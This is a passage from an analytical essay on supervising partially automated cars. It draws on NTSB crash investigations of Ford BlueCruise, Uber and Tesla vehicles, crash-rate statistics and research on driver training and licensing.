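A driver who is leaving the motorway knows that the exit is coming and chooses when to take over. This gives them practice at moving their hands and feet to the controls, using them and stabilising the car, but not at noticing that the automation has missed something. After hundreds of such takeovers, they could feel more prepared for a silent failure without being any better prepared for one.

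A collection of takeovers also leaves out every failure that the driver missed. To count those, researchers would need to record whole trips and identify every time the driver should have intervened.

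## Crashes in which supervision failed

Crash investigations document some of the failures that drivers missed. The two BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated are especially informative because both cars recorded where the driver was looking in the five seconds before impact.

### San Antonio, February 2024

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was driving on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with its hands-free BlueCruise system on. The 44-year-old driver was following navigation directions to a charging station on his way home to Houston. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the middle lane. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph, about 5 mph over the limit, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered beforehand. The Honda's driver died.

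The road was straight, dry, lit and almost empty. An attentive driver could have seen the Honda from 1,300 feet (396 metres) away, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed, whereas the stopped car on the motorway trip appeared suddenly. A woman driving ahead had changed lanes quickly to avoid the Honda, but the NTSB concluded that the Ford was too far behind for her car to have hidden it.

The table shows where the driver looked in the last five seconds. The distances assume a steady 74.7 mph.

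| Time before impact | Driver looking at | Distance to the Honda |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | Central screen | 167 to 120 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Road | 120 to 107 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Central screen | 107 to 53 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Road | 53 to 40 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Central screen | 40 to 7 m |
| 0.2 s to impact | Road | 7 to 0 m |

He looked at the road for one second in total. (The maximum of 0.4 seconds given in one passage of the NTSB's report is the length of his longest glance.) Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 80 metres to stop from this speed, so when he looked up at 120 metres, he could still have stopped if he had started braking within about 1.2 seconds. By the time he next looked at the road, he could only have swerved or reduced the force of the impact.

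A glance of 0.4 seconds gives a driver little chance to tell whether a distant car is moving. As the gap closed from 120 to 107 metres, the Honda looked only about an eighth larger. The driver also had no reason to expect a stopped car on an empty motorway. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which hazards appeared in only 1% of road scenes. After a brief look, participants missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time.

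BlueCruise's camera-based monitoring classed the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, although he spent four of the last five seconds looking at the screen. Its alert comes after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds resets the timer. His longest look at the screen in those five seconds lasted 1.6 seconds, so the timer never came close to the limit. Each look was also shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends for the design of in-car displays.

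### What the alerts did

The system had already detected him looking away for longer. It alerted him with a sound and a message 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds, and possibly eight. In total, he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

At the second alert, the Honda was about 267 metres ahead and in plain view. The driver had more than five seconds to recognise it and start braking. In one of the Swedish test-track experiments, every driver who received a takeover request nine seconds before a potential collision avoided it. But the BlueCruise alert was only a prompt to look at the road, and would have sounded the same if the road had been clear. The BlueCruise driver probably looked up, since no stronger alert followed, but by five seconds before impact he was looking at the screen again.

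Euro NCAP's current test protocol treats a driver as distracted after they have looked away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30-second period, and the count resets only after they look at the road for two seconds. A system built to that standard would probably have warned him again, but another warning may not have helped, since he had just had two.

The NTSB ruled out unfamiliarity as a cause. The driver had bought the car new, it had covered almost 12,000 miles, and his conversation with Ford showed that he understood BlueCruise. The agency blamed distraction and overreliance, which suggests the problem was trust or willingness more than a lack of knowledge. But he also told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". If he believed that, he had misjudged how much he could take in from such short glances, and practice with feedback might have corrected this. This is the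 best argument for a skill gap in this crash, though it depends on his own account after a fatal collision.

Nobody knows what the car detected, because the module that should have recorded this saved no data from the crash. The NTSB also could not obtain records for the driver's second phone.

### Philadelphia, eight days later

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Ford was doing 72.4 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The Elantra's driver had apparently stopped to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota Prius, and both of them died. Again, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

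The monitoring system recorded the 23-year-old driver as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash, and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a photograph its camera took two seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators recreated her position in a similar car and asked a person to look at a phone held there. The system consistently recorded that person as looking at the road, because the camera on the steering column had no view of the space between the wheel and the windscreen. Phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, but the NTSB could not examine the phone for other activity, so it considers phone use likely but not proven.

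The driver had also been drinking. The NTSB estimated from a hospital test that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, around twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. She had cannabis in her blood too, but the agency could not tell how much it affected her.

Her speed shortened the time she had to react. The stopped cars would have been visible for about five seconds at 71 mph, compared with almost eight at the speed limit. A car ahead had just swerved around them and may have blocked her view for part of that time, but the Ford recorded only two seconds of data about the traffic ahead, too little to show whether it did. The Ford's sensors registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence level of 0. Emergency braking requires a level of 5.

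The difference between driving skill and supervisory skill explains little about this crash. The driver was drunk, speeding and probably looking at her phone, which is dangerous in any car, and training in supervision would not have kept her from driving drunk. Automation may still have contributed by keeping the car in its lane while she looked away. In an ordinary car she might have had to put the phone down, or she might have crashed sooner.

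Unfamiliarity with BlueCruise is harder to rule out as a factor than the NTSB suggests. The agency states that unfamiliarity played no part in either crash, but elsewhere acknowledges that it could not establish how much experience this driver had with the system.

### The NTSB's findings and recommendations

The NTSB listed the probable cause of the San Antonio crash as the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely from the navigation system. It attributed this to overreliance on BlueCruise. The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda also contributed, as did the Honda's position, which may have resulted from its driver being drunk. His blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit.

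The probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, likely from a phone. The agency again cited overreliance, and also misuse. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run without the function that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit. Even with that function on, a driver could set a speed 20 mph over the limit.

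Both findings put the driver's failure first, but the six new recommendations are about vehicles and regulation:

- The US Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, covering maximum speeds, misuse and designs that keep drivers engaged.
- NHTSA should require driver monitoring that adds up short glances away and can tell looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it.
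- NHTSA should require Level 2 cars to record how the system was operating before a crash.
- NHTSA should require these cars to notify their manufacturer automatically of serious crashes.
- Ford should improve its driver monitoring in the same ways.
- Ford should keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and set tighter limits on speeding.

The NTSB also repeated an earlier call for alcohol detection in all new cars. None of the recommendations involves training drivers. The agency argues that warnings and instructions have had limited effect, and that designing systems to keep drivers engaged is a stronger approach.

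The NTSB cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations. In its letters of 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked the department, NHTSA and Ford to respond within 90 days. It had already classed the response on data recording as unacceptable, because the new recommendation replaced 2017 requests that had not led to a data-recording requirement. NHTSA had told the NTSB in July 2025 that it had the expertise to develop performance standards for driver monitoring, and it presented early research that November. NHTSA has also been investigating BlueCruise since April 2024, and it expanded that investigation into an engineering analysis in January 2025.

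Better emergency braking could prevent deaths without improving supervision. From September 2029, a US standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, and to brake automatically at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car going 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. According to research the NTSB cites, that drop in impact speed would reduce the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision from about 76% to less than 1%.

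### A paid operator in Tempe

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is a partial test of the idea that drivers fail at supervision because nobody has taught them. A Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with a developmental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car was a test vehicle designed to eventually drive without human supervision, not a Level 2 car on sale to the public. Uber had trained the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, and was paying her to watch the road and intervene.

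The NTSB found in 2019 that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Once it recognised that a collision was imminent, it delayed braking for a second, as Uber had programmed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. Vasquez had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the collision.

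The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety culture, including poor oversight of its operators and inadequate measures against complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, so there was no colleague who might have noticed the phone.

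The Tempe crash shows that a trained, paid operator can still fail to supervise. It is weaker evidence on whether training improves supervision, because this operator apparently was not trying to watch the road. A fairer test would compare trained and untrained people who were all trying to watch the road, or compare operators with and without close oversight.

Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within days of the crash. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company, but in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The outcome resembles the "moral crumple zone" that the Delft group describes, although Vasquez's choice to watch a programme makes her a less sympathetic example than a driver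 whose attention faded.

### Teslas under investigation

The first fatal partial automation crash that the NTSB investigated involved a Tesla in Williston, Florida, in 2016. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands turning the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. In a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the driver had been playing a game on his phone.

In April 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation that had led to Tesla's recall of two million cars. Its analysts had studied 467 crashes involving Autopilot in detail. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver had inadvertently switched off automatic steering. Those 111 crashes suggest that the mode errors seen in Warwickshire and Gothenburg can have serious consequences,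 though some of the drivers may simply have been inattentive.

The agency has since investigated Tesla's Full Self-Driving as well. An investigation opened in October 2024 concerns crashes in sun glare, fog and dust. Another, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or entered the wrong lane. That investigation also covers whether drivers had enough warning to intervene, which depends on the car's design as well as the driver's attention.

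KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* describes a crash in Fairfield, California, shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026. The California Highway Patrol (CHP) had closed several lanes of Interstate 80 after an earlier fatal crash. Video from the scene shows a Tesla speeding past flares and cones and hitting the back of a parked patrol car. The collision seriously injured two officers inside. The 22-year-old driver told officers that he had been asleep while using Full Self-Driving. Investigators said he was not drunk.

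KQED's article calls the car "self-driving", but Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system. The driver said that the system was on and that he was asleep, but he may have been confused or had an interest in blaming the car. If data from the car confirm his account, investigators will need to find out how long he had been asleep and whether the car gave alerts to wake him. A sleeping driver cannot use any supervisory skill, so the relevant failures would be his decision to keep driving while tired and the system's inability to detect sleep in time.

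A fatal Tesla crash in Texas earlier in the year shows why that data is worth waiting for. *NTSB Investigators Confirm Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving System In Fatal Crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports the override and notes that NHTSA is also investigating the crash. If the driver overrode the system, it would be wrong to assume that the driver was passively watching while the car made a mistake. But an override does not prove that the driver meant to take over the whole task. A driver might press the accelerator by accident, or deliberately while still expecting the car to brake for an obstacle.

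### How a jury divided the blame

A federal jury in Miami considered that question in 2025. In 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot had gone through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and seriously injured him. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. His foot was also on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, but he testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

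Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame. The jury found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

The verdict shows that a jury can hold a manufacturer partly responsible even when the driver was plainly distracted and had overridden part of the system. But it does not set a general rule, since other juries have reached different conclusions. In October 2023, a California jury found that a manufacturing defect in Autopilot was not to blame for another fatal crash. The percentages are also a judgement about fault, and do not mean that a better system would have prevented a third of such crashes.

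### What a single crash can prove

Detailed investigations can show that something is possible and rule out explanations for a crash. The San Antonio investigation showed that a driver can pass a gaze-monitoring camera's checks while barely looking at the road, and this one case is enough to refute the claim that such a camera guarantees supervision. The investigation also ruled out a hidden obstacle as an explanation.

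Crash investigations cannot show how common these failures are, because investigators rarely see the drivers who looked at a screen for just as long and then braked in time or had a clear lane. The stretch of Interstate 10 leading up to the site of the San Antonio crash had 68 recorded crashes between 2019 and 2024. People also crash into stopped vehicles while driving manually, and nobody can test whether this crash would have happened with BlueCruise off.

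A driver's state of mind is even harder to establish. The NTSB (2026) announced in a news release that overreliance had contributed to both Ford crashes. The evidence is reasonably strong for San Antonio, where the agency had data on the driver's gaze and the earlier alerts. In some other crash investigations, though, the NTSB inferred disengagement from the driver's failure to respond to an obvious hazard. A driver who was watching but expected the car to brake, like many of those who crashed in the Volvo experiments, would leave much the same evidence.

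### Whether partial automation changes crash rates

Manufacturers have published favourable figures. For the third quarter of 2024, Tesla reported one crash for every 7.08 million miles driven with Autopilot, compared with one for every 1.29 million miles when Tesla drivers were not using it. The company put the US average at one for every 670,000 miles.

The national comparison is misleading because Tesla mainly counted crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or another active restraint, while the national figure includes many milder crashes reported to the police. Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot avoids that problem, but drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway.

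An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose cars crash once every 4 million miles on motorways and once every million miles elsewhere, and that automation changes neither rate.

| | Share of miles on motorways | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| Automation on | 90% | 3.1 million |
| Automation off | 30% | 1.3 million |

The automated miles look more than twice as safe even though the system has had no effect on safety. Tesla reported a larger difference, about five and a half times, so road type alone might not explain all of it. Drivers may also switch the system off in bad weather or heavy traffic, which would move more of the risk to the manual miles. When Noah Goodall, a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type and drivers' ages, most of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared.

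Some claims also depend on how a company assigns causes. In October 2025, General Motors said that customers had driven 700 million miles hands-free with Super Cruise without a reported crash "attributed to the technology". Under a similar definition, the San Antonio crash might not count against BlueCruise, because the NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond.

Another approach is to compare crash rates for vehicles with and without the system. In a 2024 study by Jessica Cicchino, described by the NTSB, IIHS did this for Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. After accounting for differences such as headlight quality, IIHS found no reduction in crash rates from partial automation and concluded that these systems are mainly convenience features. Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, by contrast, have well-documented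 benefits.

This method avoids comparing motorway miles with city miles, but it can easily miss an effect. Suppose a fraction *u* of a car's crashes would happen in situations where its driver uses automation, and the system multiplies the risk there by *r*. The car's overall crash rate then changes by a factor of

1 − *u* + *u*·*r*

If *u* is 10%, a system that cuts or raises the risk by 30% while it is on changes the overall rate by only 3%. The IIHS result is therefore evidence against a large overall benefit, but it is consistent with a moderate benefit or harm while the system is on. The cars studied are also old, and many newer systems steer for longer and allow hands-free driving.

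Crash reports to NHTSA should help, but they are incomplete. Since 2021, manufacturers have had to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within the previous 30 seconds. These are crashes in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was involved. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35.

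Tesla's share does not show that its cars are more dangerous. Its cars send crash data to the company automatically, which is how it learned of 83% of the crashes it reported. Ford's data programmes do not transmit whether an airbag has deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Leaving out every crash that a manufacturer discovered through automatic data lowers Tesla's share from 85% to roughly 56%, calculated from the NTSB's percentages. Even that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how far each company's customers drive with the system on.

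The public version of the database also omits Tesla's written crash descriptions, which the company has asked NHTSA to treat as confidential business information. Without them, outsiders often cannot tell whether a driver missed a hazard, overrode the system or was hit from behind.

The available evidence does not show that partial automation lowers crash rates beyond what emergency braking already achieves, or that it raises them. To find out, researchers would need a full count of crashes and the miles driven with each system on, separated by type of road. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report both crashes and those miles. The recommendation that replaced it in 2026 covers what cars record about a crash, but not the miles driven with each system on.

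## What training and testing can supply

The NTSB made no recommendation about driver training after the BlueCruise crashes. But if drivers supervise badly because nobody has taught them, training is the obvious remedy. Training drivers would also be a way to test the Delft claim, because practice should improve an untrained skill but do little for a driver who cannot stay alert or does not want to.

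### What drivers would have to learn

Casner and Hutchins (2019), in *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, proposed a minimum standard based on what airlines teach pilots about automation. Their list covers three subjects:

- the car, including what each function does, how to tell which functions are on, which sensors they rely on, and how a software update can change them
- the driver, including how vigilance falls within about 15 to 20 minutes and how people overestimate their ability to take over
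- the task, including the likelihood that the driver will be held responsible, and the value of deciding before a trip when to use the automation.

Drivers should look over the car before setting off, because a mattress on the roof can block the camera that finds the lane markings, and a child's bumper sticker can cover a radar sensor. Casner and Hutchins also want drivers to make it a policy to leave the automation off when they are drowsy, and to have a set place to rest their hands and feet. In one study they cite, drivers moved their feet away from the brake pedal, and sometimes underneath it.

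For *Challenges for automated vehicle driver training*, Merriman, Plant and colleagues at the University of Southampton reviewed 68 papers on training for ordinary cars and found eight recurring themes, including hazard perception, situation awareness, workload and mental models. They found a ninth, trust, in 26 papers on training for automated cars. The programmes they analysed taught drivers the automated system's limits and how to switch it on, switch it off and take over, but not what to do while the car was driving. At Level 2, drivers have to supervise the car during that time, so the programmes left out supervision.

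Driving examiners were more sceptical. *A practitioner's View of Driver Training for automated driving From Driving Examiners* (Heikoop, Calvert and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-hour discussion with eleven Dutch examiners in September 2018. All eleven thought that drivers needed to understand their assistance systems and that carmakers and dealers explained these systems too little. They worried that the systems could surprise drivers. For example, a driver might forget that adaptive cruise control is on and find the car accelerating on the exit slip road.

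The examiners also agreed that nobody should expect drivers to monitor an automated system. The examiners monitor learners for a living, and they find it very demanding and needed extensive training to do it. They did not think it viable to train everyone for this. They disagreed about how drivers should learn to use assistance systems. Some thought only repeated exposure would help, because the car's decisions are so opaque, while others favoured teaching drivers step by step to anticipate those decisions. The researchers worked from minutes and memory, and they caution that the paper's conclusions are their own.

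### Learning where the system fails

A system's limits are probably the easiest part to teach. Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023), in *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, randomly assigned 45 drivers to three equal groups. One had no training, one read an owner's manual, and the third took an online course with questions, feedback and 20 video clips of road scenes. The third group also learned an acronym for the steps in switching the automation on, which the team had worked out in *A new approach for Training Needs Analysis* (2023): recognise the alert, decide whether conditions are suitable, position the car and activate the system.

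Everyone then drove five motorway scenarios in a simulator and decided each time whether to switch the automation on. This was safe in two of them, while the other three had potholes, debris or glare.

Both trained groups made better decisions than the untrained group, because they switched the automation on less often when it was unsafe. Based on the published test statistics, a randomly chosen driver from the manual group would score higher than one from the untrained group about 81% of the time, counting ties as half. For the online course, the figure is 85%. Comparing the course group with the manual group gives a figure close to 50%.

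People made decisions as well after reading the manual as after taking the course, though the course made the decisions less mentally demanding. The course took about 45 minutes, while most people finished the manual in about 15. But the manual helps only if people read it, and Casner and Hutchins describe the owner's manual as a seldom-used reference in the glove box.

Training also left many mistakes uncorrected. In an earlier evaluation of the same videos, Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023) found that the videos and manual together improved drivers' understanding more than the manual alone. But after training, 35% to 47% of drivers still wrongly thought the automation was safe to use in five conditions, including glare and sharp bends. Before training, 73% to 97% had thought so.

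These experiments tested whether drivers knew when to switch on a hypothetical system that needed little or no monitoring. Each simulator scenario ended once the driver had decided, so the experiments did not test whether trained drivers would catch a failure later. In the Volvo track experiments, all the drivers had heard about the car's limits, and over a quarter still hit the obstacle.

Training may need to include experience of the system failing. According to the review by Merriman and colleagues, drivers can lose limits from their mental model if they have only read about them, but tend to retain those they have also experienced. In a simulator, a driver could experience several times the car failing to brake for a stopped vehicle. But drivers who are told about too many limits may stop using a system even where it works well.

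Practice of this kind seems the best way to teach drivers to intervene early, but there is little evidence that it works. In the studies that Merriman and colleagues reviewed, an alarm usually warned drivers when the system reached its limits, so they learned to respond to alarms, but at Level 2 they also have to act without one. DeGuzman's results are promising, but the experiment had no untrained group.

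### Checking the mirrors before taking over

In a University of Nottingham simulator study of a Level 3 car, experienced drivers first trained on their own for 15 minutes. One group read a document based on the manual for a Level 2 car. The other watched a narrated presentation built around a checklist called CHAT ("check, assess, takeover"). The table shows results from *More not less driver training needed for semi-automated cars* (2020), a summary by the RAC Foundation, the British motoring charity that funded the work.

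| After the car asked the driver to take over | CHAT group | Manual group |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed a car following too closely | 90% | 24% |
| Average time to first glance at the road | 7.3 s | 21 s |
| Average time before glances at a phone or other task stopped | 1.8 s | 11.2 s |

The CHAT group also checked their mirrors more often, even while the car was driving. These are large differences for 15 minutes of training, but the comparison was uneven because the manual described a lower level of automation, so its readers had learned less about the car they were about to use. The researchers also acknowledge that drivers were probably motivated to do what they had just been taught, and that a checklist cannot replace knowledge and practice.

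The takeovers were planned and came with plenty of warning. A Level 2 driver who took 7.3 seconds to look up would already have hit the stopped car on the motorway trip. The extra mirror checks during automated driving are more relevant to Level 2, because they could help a driver choose faster between braking and changing lane.

Practice also improves takeovers. Merriman and colleagues' review describes trained drivers who responded faster to takeover requests, kept the car steadier and had fewer collisions. In one study, though, training did not reduce workload, perhaps because a single session was too short for the procedure to become automatic. A larger simulator study, with 113 participants, compared simple training with a fuller programme that combined theory with practice of specific manoeuvres. *Impact of training and in-vehicle task performance on manual control recovery*, a case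 study from the UK's REF 2021 assessment of university research, reports that practising with the system and learning its logic improved performance in a fully automated car.

None of these results shows that drivers become better at checking which mode the car is in. Training should be able to teach them to glance at the display after every change of control, as drivers learn to check a mirror before signalling. With that habit, the Warwickshire driver would have seen that Autopilot was off, but the Gothenburg drivers would still not have learned why they kept switching Level 2 off by accident.

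### Eight driving assessors in a traffic jam

Researchers put professional assessors in the driver's role to find out what a driving test for automated cars should examine. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) reports results from eight people who train new examiners at the CBR, the Dutch driver testing organisation. Automated lane keeping systems are a type of Level 3 system, and the one in this study was for traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

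The assessors sat in the back of a Renault Espace, at a dummy steering wheel and pedals, and watched the road ahead on a screen. A professional driver in front, hidden by a partition, drove the car and imitated the automation. The assessors pressed two buttons on the wheel to switch the system on or take over, and described their thoughts aloud. The main part of the drive averaged 73 minutes.

The car issued 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests, and the assessors also took over 43 times without being asked. An AI language model identified themes in the transcripts, and a researcher checked the quotations against the recordings. From these themes, Bazilinskyy and colleagues proposed that a test should examine whether a candidate:

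- checks all round the car after a takeover request
- looks for the reason behind the request
- takes over unprompted when the car is disrupting traffic, for example by leaving a large gap
- confirms which mode the car is in and operates the controls reliably.

All four depend on continuous supervision. The assessors kept watching the road and mirrors, much as a Level 2 driver should, although Level 3 allowed them to stop. One said that "hands-off, brain-off" did not work for him.

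This describes good supervision better than it predicts how ordinary drivers will behave. One assessor attributed his alertness to a professional habit, and another thought ordinary drivers would check their mirrors less. Having to talk continuously may also have kept the assessors alert. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a longer study in which new Level 2 users reported doing more unrelated activities over time and feeling less uncomfortable about not monitoring the car closely.

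The setup could not test handling either, since the hidden driver did all the steering and braking. The experimenters decided when to issue requests, sometimes at random, so the experiment itself caused some of the assessors' confusion about the reasons for them.

### Attention over a long drive

A Dutch driving test lasts about 30 minutes and would allow only brief periods of automation. Bazilinskyy and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to judge whether someone can keep supervising once the drive becomes monotonous. An examiner in the next seat would also give the candidate a strong reason to pay attention, so someone could pass and still stop watching the road a month later.

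I expect little from lessons that simply tell people to concentrate, although training might seem better suited to this problem because it can last longer. Even Casner and Hutchins concede that reminding drivers about the limits of their attention has no history of success. They still think it worthwhile because similar teaching has helped in military and civil aviation.

A more realistic aim is to teach drivers to recognise when they should not be supervising. They can learn to switch the automation off when drowsy, or to take a break after an hour. Drivers can make these decisions while they are still alert, but learning to do so would not make them better at noticing a stopped car fifty minutes into a drive.

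### Whether training lasts, and whether drivers would take it

The Southampton and Nottingham simulator experiments tested drivers straight after training, so they cannot show whether anyone drove differently a month later. Casner and Hutchins cite two studies in which simple introductory advice had lasting effects on how drivers perceived and used automation, but they offer no evidence that such advice reduces crashes.

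Casner and Hutchins report that American teenagers who took driver training seemed to crash as often as those who did not. They argue that training for automation could do better, because most teenage crashes involved aggressive driving or alcohol, which extra practice does not address, while a driver whose car does something unexpected during a lesson quickly learns why attention matters. This is plausible, but the distraction in the BlueCruise crashes looks more like the teenagers' aggressive driving and drinking than like a lack of instruction.

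Voluntary training also has to attract drivers who do not know they need it. The AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) describes an American experiment in which people drove a 2023 Mustang Mach-E along a 107-mile route. They believed they were testing a prototype, and nobody told them to use the training materials. Half could watch a video while parked, and the other half could play short interactive lessons at set points along the road. Everyone also had a flip-book on the passenger seat.

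More than 80% of drivers with the interactive lessons completed most or all of them, and they were significantly more likely to report using the lessons than the video or flip-book. Interactive lessons could reach people who would never read a manual. But the researchers chose a quiet route and safe places for each lesson, which would be hard to do for every journey. They also did not test whether the lessons improved driving.

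### What a licence requires

Most drivers can still use a Level 2 car without showing that they can supervise one. According to Merriman and colleagues' review, current driving tests do not require monitoring or takeover skills, and in May 2026 Bazilinskyy and colleagues still described such skills as missing from traditional training and examination. The British practical test, for example, includes following a satnav but does not require candidates to supervise lane centring.

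This is beginning to change in the European Union. A directive on driving licences, adopted in October 2025, adds the safe use of driver assistance systems to what candidates must know, though this is a lower standard than showing an examiner that they can supervise such a system. Member states have three years to put the directive into national law and another year to prepare, so many people taking a test in late 2026 will not yet face the requirement.

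There is no consensus that licensing rules should go further. SWOV describes a 2020 analysis that found custom training could be worthwhile but did not necessarily belong in driving lessons or licence requirements. In other research that SWOV cites, all the examiners wanted training to cover the most common assistance systems.

### The case against compulsory training

The simplest objection to training every existing driver is the cost. Britain has about 40 million licence holders, according to the RAC Foundation. If each took a two-hour lesson at an assumed £40 an hour, it would cost £3.2 billion, and many of them do not own a Level 2 car. Adding a few questions to the theory test would cost far less but would reach only new drivers.

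Lessons about a particular system can also stop applying. A software update may change where the system works or how it warns the driver, and people borrow and rent cars with different systems. Casner and Hutchins would therefore teach general principles that apply across makes, such as checking the mode display and expecting unknown limits. The car could provide lessons on the details, updated when its software changes. This answers much of the objection, but a driver who learned only the general principles would not know about the 65 mph limit on braking for stopped vehicles.

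Mandatory training is harder to justify when nobody has shown which training works. *Driver Training Research and Guidelines for Automated Vehicle Technology*, a US report, found no established methods for training drivers to use these systems. Governments could run trials that follow trained and untrained drivers for a year before requiring everyone to take a course.

Training might make some drivers less safe by making them overconfident. In a Swedish experiment from 1996, Nils Petter Gregersen had one group of learners practise braking and avoiding obstacles on a slippery road, and showed another group how limited their ability was. The practice group rated their skill more highly but performed no better. Takeover practice could have a similar effect if drivers always succeed and conclude that they can safely look at a phone. It would be better to let them fail in a simulator. Merriman,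 Revell and Plant found no significant difference in how trust changed between the three groups in their experiment, so there is no sign there that training raises trust in the automation, but they did not measure drivers' confidence in themselves.

These objections count more against a long compulsory course than against a short test of knowledge. Drivers who do not know that a Level 2 car needs supervision endanger other people, and teaching them this takes minutes. The case for compulsory practice is weaker until someone shows that its benefits last.

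### Pilots, test operators and private motorists

People who argue for more training usually point to aviation. Casner and Hutchins describe how airlines taught pilots about the automation, the limits of their own attention, and working as a team. Some pilots who trusted the automation too much even received "turn-it-off training". They note that crash rates settled at a low level in the late 1990s and early 2000s, around the time of these efforts. But airlines also adopted better terrain warning systems in the same period, so it is unclear from the timing how much of the improvement came from training.

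Pilots also work within a system that provides much more than lessons, as do people who supervise experimental automated cars, to a lesser extent. Guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, covers how companies should select, train and oversee these operators, including procedures before and after each shift. It suggests at least three years of driving experience, according to FenderBender's *Safety Group Notes Need for Human Oversight with AVs* (2019).

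| Safeguard | Airline pilots | Test operators | Private motorists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Medical, skill and experience requirements | Criteria set by the employer | A driving licence |
| Repeated checks | Regular tests in a simulator | Oversight by the employer | Possible at licence renewal, at a high cost |
| Second person | Another qualified pilot, who monitors | A second operator at some companies | Sometimes a passenger, usually untrained |
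| Control of working conditions | Duty limits and required procedures | Shift procedures | The driver's own judgement |

Selecting drivers by ability would exclude many of the people Level 2 systems are supposed to help, and the examiners' doubts suggest that a strict standard might exclude most drivers. Repeated checks are more feasible. A simulator test every few years could catch lost skills and outdated beliefs, but drivers would still be at their most attentive while taking it.

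The second person is the hardest to replace. A pilot who stops paying attention has a colleague whose job is to notice, and Uber's operator in Tempe had one too until a few months before the crash. A camera could monitor a private motorist instead, but it can only prompt the driver to look up. Casner and Hutchins suggest that cars could do more of what a good co-pilot does, for example by pointing out a cyclist who is hard to see at night, or advising the driver to switch off the automation before a troublesome junction. Carmakers could base the junction advice on crash records, so that it wouldn't depend on the car's sensors recognising the danger.
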